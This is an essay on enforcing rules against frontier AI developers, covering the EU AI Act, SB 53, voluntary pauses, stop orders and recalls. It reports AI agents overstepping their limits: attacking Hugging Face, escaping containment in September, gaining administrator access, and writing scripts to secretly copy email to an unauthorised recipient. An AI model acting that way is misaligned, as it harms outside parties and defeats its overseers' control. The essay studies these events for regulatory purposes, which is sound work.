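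Lawyers in Europe disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The act exempts some research done before a product goes on sale, but it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess those risks.

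An incident can also happen without harm. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. The company may have broken no law, but a regulator would want to know about the incident because another agent might run such scripts.

A regulator that must establish a breach before acting may spend months on a legal argument while the developer's agents keep running. In incidents like those at Hugging Face, the danger was obvious well before anyone had settled the law, so the regulator would need a power like a mine inspector's to clear a dangerous area.

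### Pauses without an order

Both companies slowed down after the incidents. OpenAI said in August that it had paused the training of models intended for deployment for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

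After the 20 September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run. It also announced a wider pause of training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. At the end of that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

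The companies presented these steps as their own decisions, and no regulator announced an order requiring them. The EU's first requests and California's subpoena came in October, after all of the steps had been taken. Fear of lawsuits or new laws may have played a part, since a senator was already asking questions in September. But the companies had plenty of other reasons to stop, including the risk that their agents would do more damage to their own systems.

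The pauses are good evidence that a developer can hold back a valuable product when it is worried enough, but much weaker evidence for responsive regulation, because a developer that stops voluntarily also decides when it has fixed the problem and whether to tell anyone how. It may decide well, but the 20 September escape came after OpenAI had paused training, strengthened its security and restarted, so at least one of those decisions was too optimistic.

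### Surviving so far

On the more hopeful of two readings, this record is what Ayres and Braithwaite would expect, because the early lapses were survivable and people learned from them. OpenAI now isolates its agents better, and it caught the September escape within minutes. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company should have informed the affected organisations much sooner and had learned to do so even with partial information. The Australian government is considering a law that would make such reports compulsory, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. A regulator that had tried to shut the company down in July would have lost some of this cooperation.

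The other reading is that surviving past incidents can't show that the next one will be survivable. All 80 losses of control ended without a catastrophe, but that would still have been 45 percent likely if each had carried a 1 percent chance of one. With 95 percent confidence, the record rules out only risks of about 3.7 percent or more per incident, because 80 incidents without a catastrophe would be less than 5 percent likely at those levels. It can't exclude a risk of 3 percent per incident, which would be intolerable.

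Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that every incident is equally dangerous. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model comparable in size to the company's best public models at the time. Later models will be more capable, so the 80 incidents come from a period that is already ending. Incidents may also be getting more frequent. Hindustan Times cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, against a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The increase is small, and publicity about the Hugging Face attack could explain it, since it may have made people more likely to report incidents.

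Which of the two readings is right depends largely on what kept the damage small. If outside defences stopped the agents, and those defences improve along with the models, the record is reassuring. But at Hugging Face the agents seem to have taken little because they were not looking for much. The investigators thought the agents were after test materials, the only customer content they accessed. California alleges that agents had meanwhile obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. If so, they could have done far more harm than they did.

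Defenders of the hopeful reading can reply that people learn about any new hazard this way, and that a regulator learns more from 80 small failures than from none. They are right that the failures are useful. Someone who studied all 80 could find out how agents get past their restrictions, which warning signs come first and how long staff take to respond, and could then write better upstream duties. They could do this without estimating the chance of catastrophe, but they would need the details of all 80 incidents, and by November the public had heard of only 27.

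## Sanctions available against AI developers

A regulator would need a legal right to demand the details of all 80 incidents, and some way to respond if OpenAI refused or gave misleading answers. The European Union's AI Act provides both, and also lets regulators take a model off the market. American laws on frontier developers rely mostly on small fines, and proposals to strengthen them differ over when a regulator should be able to stop a model.

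### The steps in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control.

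The AI Office's mildest step is an optional "structured dialogue" with the developer, which it can hold before taking any other step. The next is a formal request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance, and it must warn the developer that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

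If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also test a model to investigate a risk to the whole EU, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel. It can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release.

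After that, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its basic duties, such as documenting the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It can also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk to the whole EU, and it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers safeguards during its dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

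The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request to take these measures. Article 101 of the act limits the fine to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a developer that breaks the act's rules, misleads the Commission or refuses access to a model. Using the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's sales triple in a year, the 3 percent limit equals 1 percent of its current sales.

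The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. On a plain reading, it can request a withdrawal without first evaluating the model, if the withdrawal is necessary and appropriate. The act therefore allows for Gunningham and Sinclair's exception for catastrophic risks. But a recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page also gives developers the procedural rights in an earlier EU regulation on product checks, which normally allow a company at least ten working days to respond before the authorities impose a measure. In an urgent case, the authorities can act without waiting for a response. They would often need to, since the OpenAI agents entered and left Hugging Face's systems within three days.

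On paper, the act is a nearly complete enforcement pyramid, with a base, several middle levels and a severe sanction at the top, but it lacks a requirement for approval before release. Developers must notify the AI Office of their most advanced models, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. This gives the office a chance to examine a model early, but the model goes on sale unless the Commission intervenes.

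### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

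The requests about training data are close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The AI Office first talked with companies, then escalated with those that did not take part. A missing summary is easy to notice and correct, so the delay did little irreversible damage.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the year's incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had been reporting incidents, as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had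 changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations can follow. By early December, the Commission had not announced any evaluation, withdrawal or fine under the act involving a frontier developer, although it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

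Four months of questions could mean that the Commission is patient or reluctant to go further. Before the powers began, campaigners urged it to use them early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Soares also reports that the Commission had announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, and that President Trump responded by warning that the EU would pay "a very big price". The fine is some evidence that the Commission will punish a large American company, but Trump's response gives it a reason to hesitate next time.

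In November, several organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders asking for the full range of steps, up to market removal and fines. According to Uuk's summary, the letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' own declarations, on which the act's most demanding duties depend, for instance by verifying how much computing power a developer used. This request may matter more, because without that capacity the Commission could move up the pyramid quickly and still punish the wrong company. The AI Office has made a start by opening channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointing a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler.

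**Signatories of the Code of Practice.** The Commission treats developers more gently if they have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that describes how to meet the act's duties. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories can show compliance by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other developers. The AI Office also promised to help signatories in particular, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

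This is a reasonable way to begin a relationship, because tit-for-tat starts with trust. It becomes less reasonable if the Commission keeps rewarding a company for signing after learning how it behaves. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and the Commission has had to question both about agents that attacked outsiders. Meta's refusal to sign might justify closer questions, but it is not evidence that Meta's models are more dangerous.

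### State fines and a voluntary accord

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's maximum does not rise for repeat violations. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315.

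These laws resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the state doesn't have to approve the rules each company writes for itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the state laws don't guarantee that a developer's framework is adequate. A developer could write a weak framework, follow it and owe no penalty.

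The fines are tiny relative to the largest developers' revenue. In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. If that unconfirmed figure is about right, a $1 million fine would be about 0.0014 percent of a year's revenue.

| | Status in December 2026 | Largest financial penalty | As a share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers since 2 August 2026 | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 3%, if the previous year's turnover was the same |
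| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 0.0014% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.0014%, then 0.0043% |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None | 0% |

A fine deters a violation if its amount, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. In the earlier example, a developer saved $50 million by skipping a safety test and had a 50 percent chance of being caught, so the fine had to exceed $100 million. New York's higher penalty would cost that developer an expected $1.5 million. The EU's maximum fine would exceed $100 million for any developer with a turnover above about $3.3 billion. State fines could still exceed the gain from filing a report late, since filing on time costs very little.

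If a state proved that a developer had ignored its own safety framework, the developer might lose customers as well as pay a fine, and injured people might find it easier to sue. But stronger sanctions depend heavily on the courts, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI under general laws shows. SB 53 itself gives the attorney general no power to order a model offline, so the next step above a modest fine is a long lawsuit.

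The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no penalties, and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A voluntary scheme can still influence companies if they expect something stricter when it fails. Trump weakened that threat by promising never to "stifle" AI. The Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A binding federal law is therefore more likely than it was in September, although Trump could veto one.

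The federal government may also use an unwritten sanction. ARI asserts that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, the government already uses one of the pyramid's most severe responses, but developers don't know how to avoid it. In Scholz's model, a penalty encourages compliance only if good behaviour reduces it. If a developer's release might be blocked whether or not it runs its safety tests, the threat gives it no extra reason to run them.

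### When to persuade and when to stop

An early proposal, from 2023, was to require developers to get a government licence before deploying a new frontier model widely, and possibly before training one. A training licence would require developers to protect the model from theft and assess its risks before each large training run. The case for licensing training was that someone could steal a model before its release, and a company could use it internally long before selling it.

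Under such a system, enforcement against an unlicensed release would start with a stop order, because the developer would have no right to proceed. If a licensed developer broke the rules, the regulator could use publicity and fines for smaller lapses and revoke the licence for the worst ones. The advocates of licensing thought it was justified only for the most dangerous activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They also worried that regulators lacked expertise and that the cost would keep out new companies. Those remain good reasons not to license every model, but the incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for some control over models still in training.

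In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that regulators start mostly with broad principles for developers, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and add detailed rules as they learn more. They argued that the risks are changing, safety practices are still new, and developers know more than regulators about how to improve those practices. They thought regulators were better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed instructions. They also warned that a developer might be unable to compensate its victims in full, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

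A regulator enforcing a broad principle almost has to start with persuasion. If the law requires a model to be "secure", the regulator and the developer first have to agree on what that means, and it would be unfair to punish the developer for guessing wrong. A stop order needs a more definite requirement, because a regulator can act much faster on a rule that no model may run without working monitoring than on a duty to be careful. Schuett and colleagues accept that lawmakers could write some requirements as rules from the beginning, and the conditions for stopping a model are good candidates. They also want regulators and outside experts to watch developers closely, because developers' interests differ from the public's. Without that oversight, developers would judge their own compliance with the principles.

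It would be safer to base a stop order on facts that an inspector can check, such as a failed safeguard, than on a developer's warnings about its own system. Virkkunen suspects that such warnings may be partly marketing, but says that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not sell it, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Making this a legal rule would encourage companies to stop warning people.

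Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large developers as companies, based for example on their research spending, rather than to models that pass a technical threshold. A threshold for the computing power used in training goes out of date quickly. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini was much smaller than o1 but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Developers could also keep a model just under the threshold.

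Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, so their proposal doesn't assign breaches to rungs. But it would help a regulator track behaviour. If duties apply to the company, its record of late reports and failed safeguards carries over when it replaces one model with another, and tit-for-tat depends on that record. A law aimed at companies can also cover internal research, where most of the known incidents occurred. Lawmakers could impose duties on developers and still let the regulator stop one model rather than sanction the whole company.

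ARI's blueprint comes closest to specifying which breaches regulators should treat with patience. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would continuously test their models and inspect their safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

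Developers would be penalized for knowingly false statements and missing records. A developer that corrected an error in its filings in good faith would be protected, and no developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. These protections would partly solve the problem raised by California's lawsuit, in which OpenAI's admissions became evidence against it. But ARI would leave state law in place, so a state could still sue.

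If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they settled it. As with the American mining rule for dangers that nobody knows how to remove, the regulator wouldn't have to prove that disaster is near. This power is the strongest part of the blueprint, but it could be expensive. A regulator could halt a model just by refusing to agree, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

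For more urgent dangers, named senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or use, or recall the model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The short limit would make officials less afraid of using the power, while still leaving enough time to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Three days may be too short to collect the evidence, so the order would remain in force for a fixed period while the court decided.

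ARI's plan also has weaknesses as a repeated game. The regulator could raise the minimum standard whenever a developer proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, and could never lower the margin of safety. Scholz found that demanding more from cooperative firms makes cooperation less worthwhile, so a developer might keep quiet about a safeguard that it could afford but would rather not be forced to use. The system would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have some reason to keep cooperating while renewal remained uncertain, but much less if Congress clearly meant to let the system lapse.

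### Would anyone believe the top sanction?

The broadcasting regulator Ayres and Braithwaite describe could seldom use its one drastic power, and closing a frontier AI developer would be even harder. Businesses build products on the developer's models, and governments may rely on them too. If a regulator closed one of the five leading American developers, many of its customers would depend on the remaining four. European regulators would also have to consider how the US government might retaliate.

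A narrower order is a more credible threat because it harms customers less. As a rough estimate, suppose customers value a developer's services at the $70 billion a year they pay for them and can't switch to a rival. Closing the developer for a year would then cost them $70 billion. A two-week suspension of one model that brings in a tenth of the developer's sales would cost them about $270 million, or 1/260 as much.

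Suppose also that the possible disaster would cost $1 trillion, and that either closing the company or ordering a two-week stop would prevent it. Closing the company is worthwhile only if the regulator believes the chance of disaster is at least 7 percent, while the two-week stop is worthwhile at a chance of about one in 3,700. An AI regulator will rarely have enough evidence to believe in a 7 percent chance, and a developer can work that out. The developer therefore has more reason to fear the two-week stop than closure, because the regulator could justify the stop on the evidence it is likely to have.

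These numbers are illustrative. Both orders would cost less than shown because customers can often switch, but more because many value the service above its price. Repeated stops would also add to the cost. Under most reasonable assumptions, though, the narrower order would still cost much less.

A temporary stop can still hurt the developer. Two weeks was a quarter of the time between OpenAI's two summer releases. When competitors are close, a delay that long could matter more than a fine, because money can't restore a lost lead. The regulator could lengthen the stop with each violation, which would give it penalties between a fine and revocation. OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused some of their work for weeks without closing, so at least those two could survive an order to do the same.

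The main objection is that stopping one model may not fix the underlying problem. If a company's security is poor, all its models are vulnerable, and it could move its customers to another model with the same weakness. In that case, the order should cover the dangerous activity, such as running agents with internet access, whichever model the company uses. OpenAI did something similar after its September incident, when it paused work in which its most capable models used tools.

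Officials could also misuse a power that is easy to use, for example by holding up a release to favour a competitor or punish a company that had criticised them. This is a serious concern if ARI is right that the administration already blocks releases without giving its criteria. Written conditions, a short expiry date and quick court review would reduce the danger but would also slow the regulator down.

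Revocation would still be useful against a developer that ignored shorter stops or repeatedly lied to inspectors. By then, the regulator would have a record of failed attempts to persuade it, and customers would have had time to look for alternatives. This makes revocation more believable as a last resort than as a response to a first offence. But it takes so long to reach that it can't be the main protection against a disaster that might come first.

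### What a withdrawal can reach

A stop order works best when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can then block access for everyone or just for users in one country. The developer must be able to do this quickly. Soares reports that American lawmakers have proposed requiring a "kill switch" for models that pose severe risks.

Withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop its developer from running it elsewhere. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when they were not on sale, so a withdrawal order would not have directly prevented the attack. The Commission might well get OpenAI to test its models more safely by threatening its European sales, but only if the Commission knew about the danger beforehand. An American regulator with authority over OpenAI's computers could order the company to stop the test.

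A recall can't recover every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week users had posted them on several websites. Even if a regulator persuaded 99.9 percent of the 10,000 people who had downloaded a dangerous model to delete it, ten people would still have copies and could make more.

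A recall would still have some value. Large websites would stop hosting the model, and most businesses would stop using it. Making the model harder to find might prevent much of the harm from ordinary misuse. It would do far less against a determined group that needed only one copy to make a biological weapon.

Theft of a model creates a different problem, because the developer may still be serving the model to legitimate customers. If the model is good at finding weaknesses in software, an order to shut it down would take it away from people who use it to repair those weaknesses, while the thieves would keep their copy. A regulator might do better to let trusted defenders keep using the model and order the developer to fix its own security before training another.

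A regulator cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, so it has to decide beforehand whether to allow publication. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the regulator could allow a limited release, watch what happens, and still order the developer to stop.
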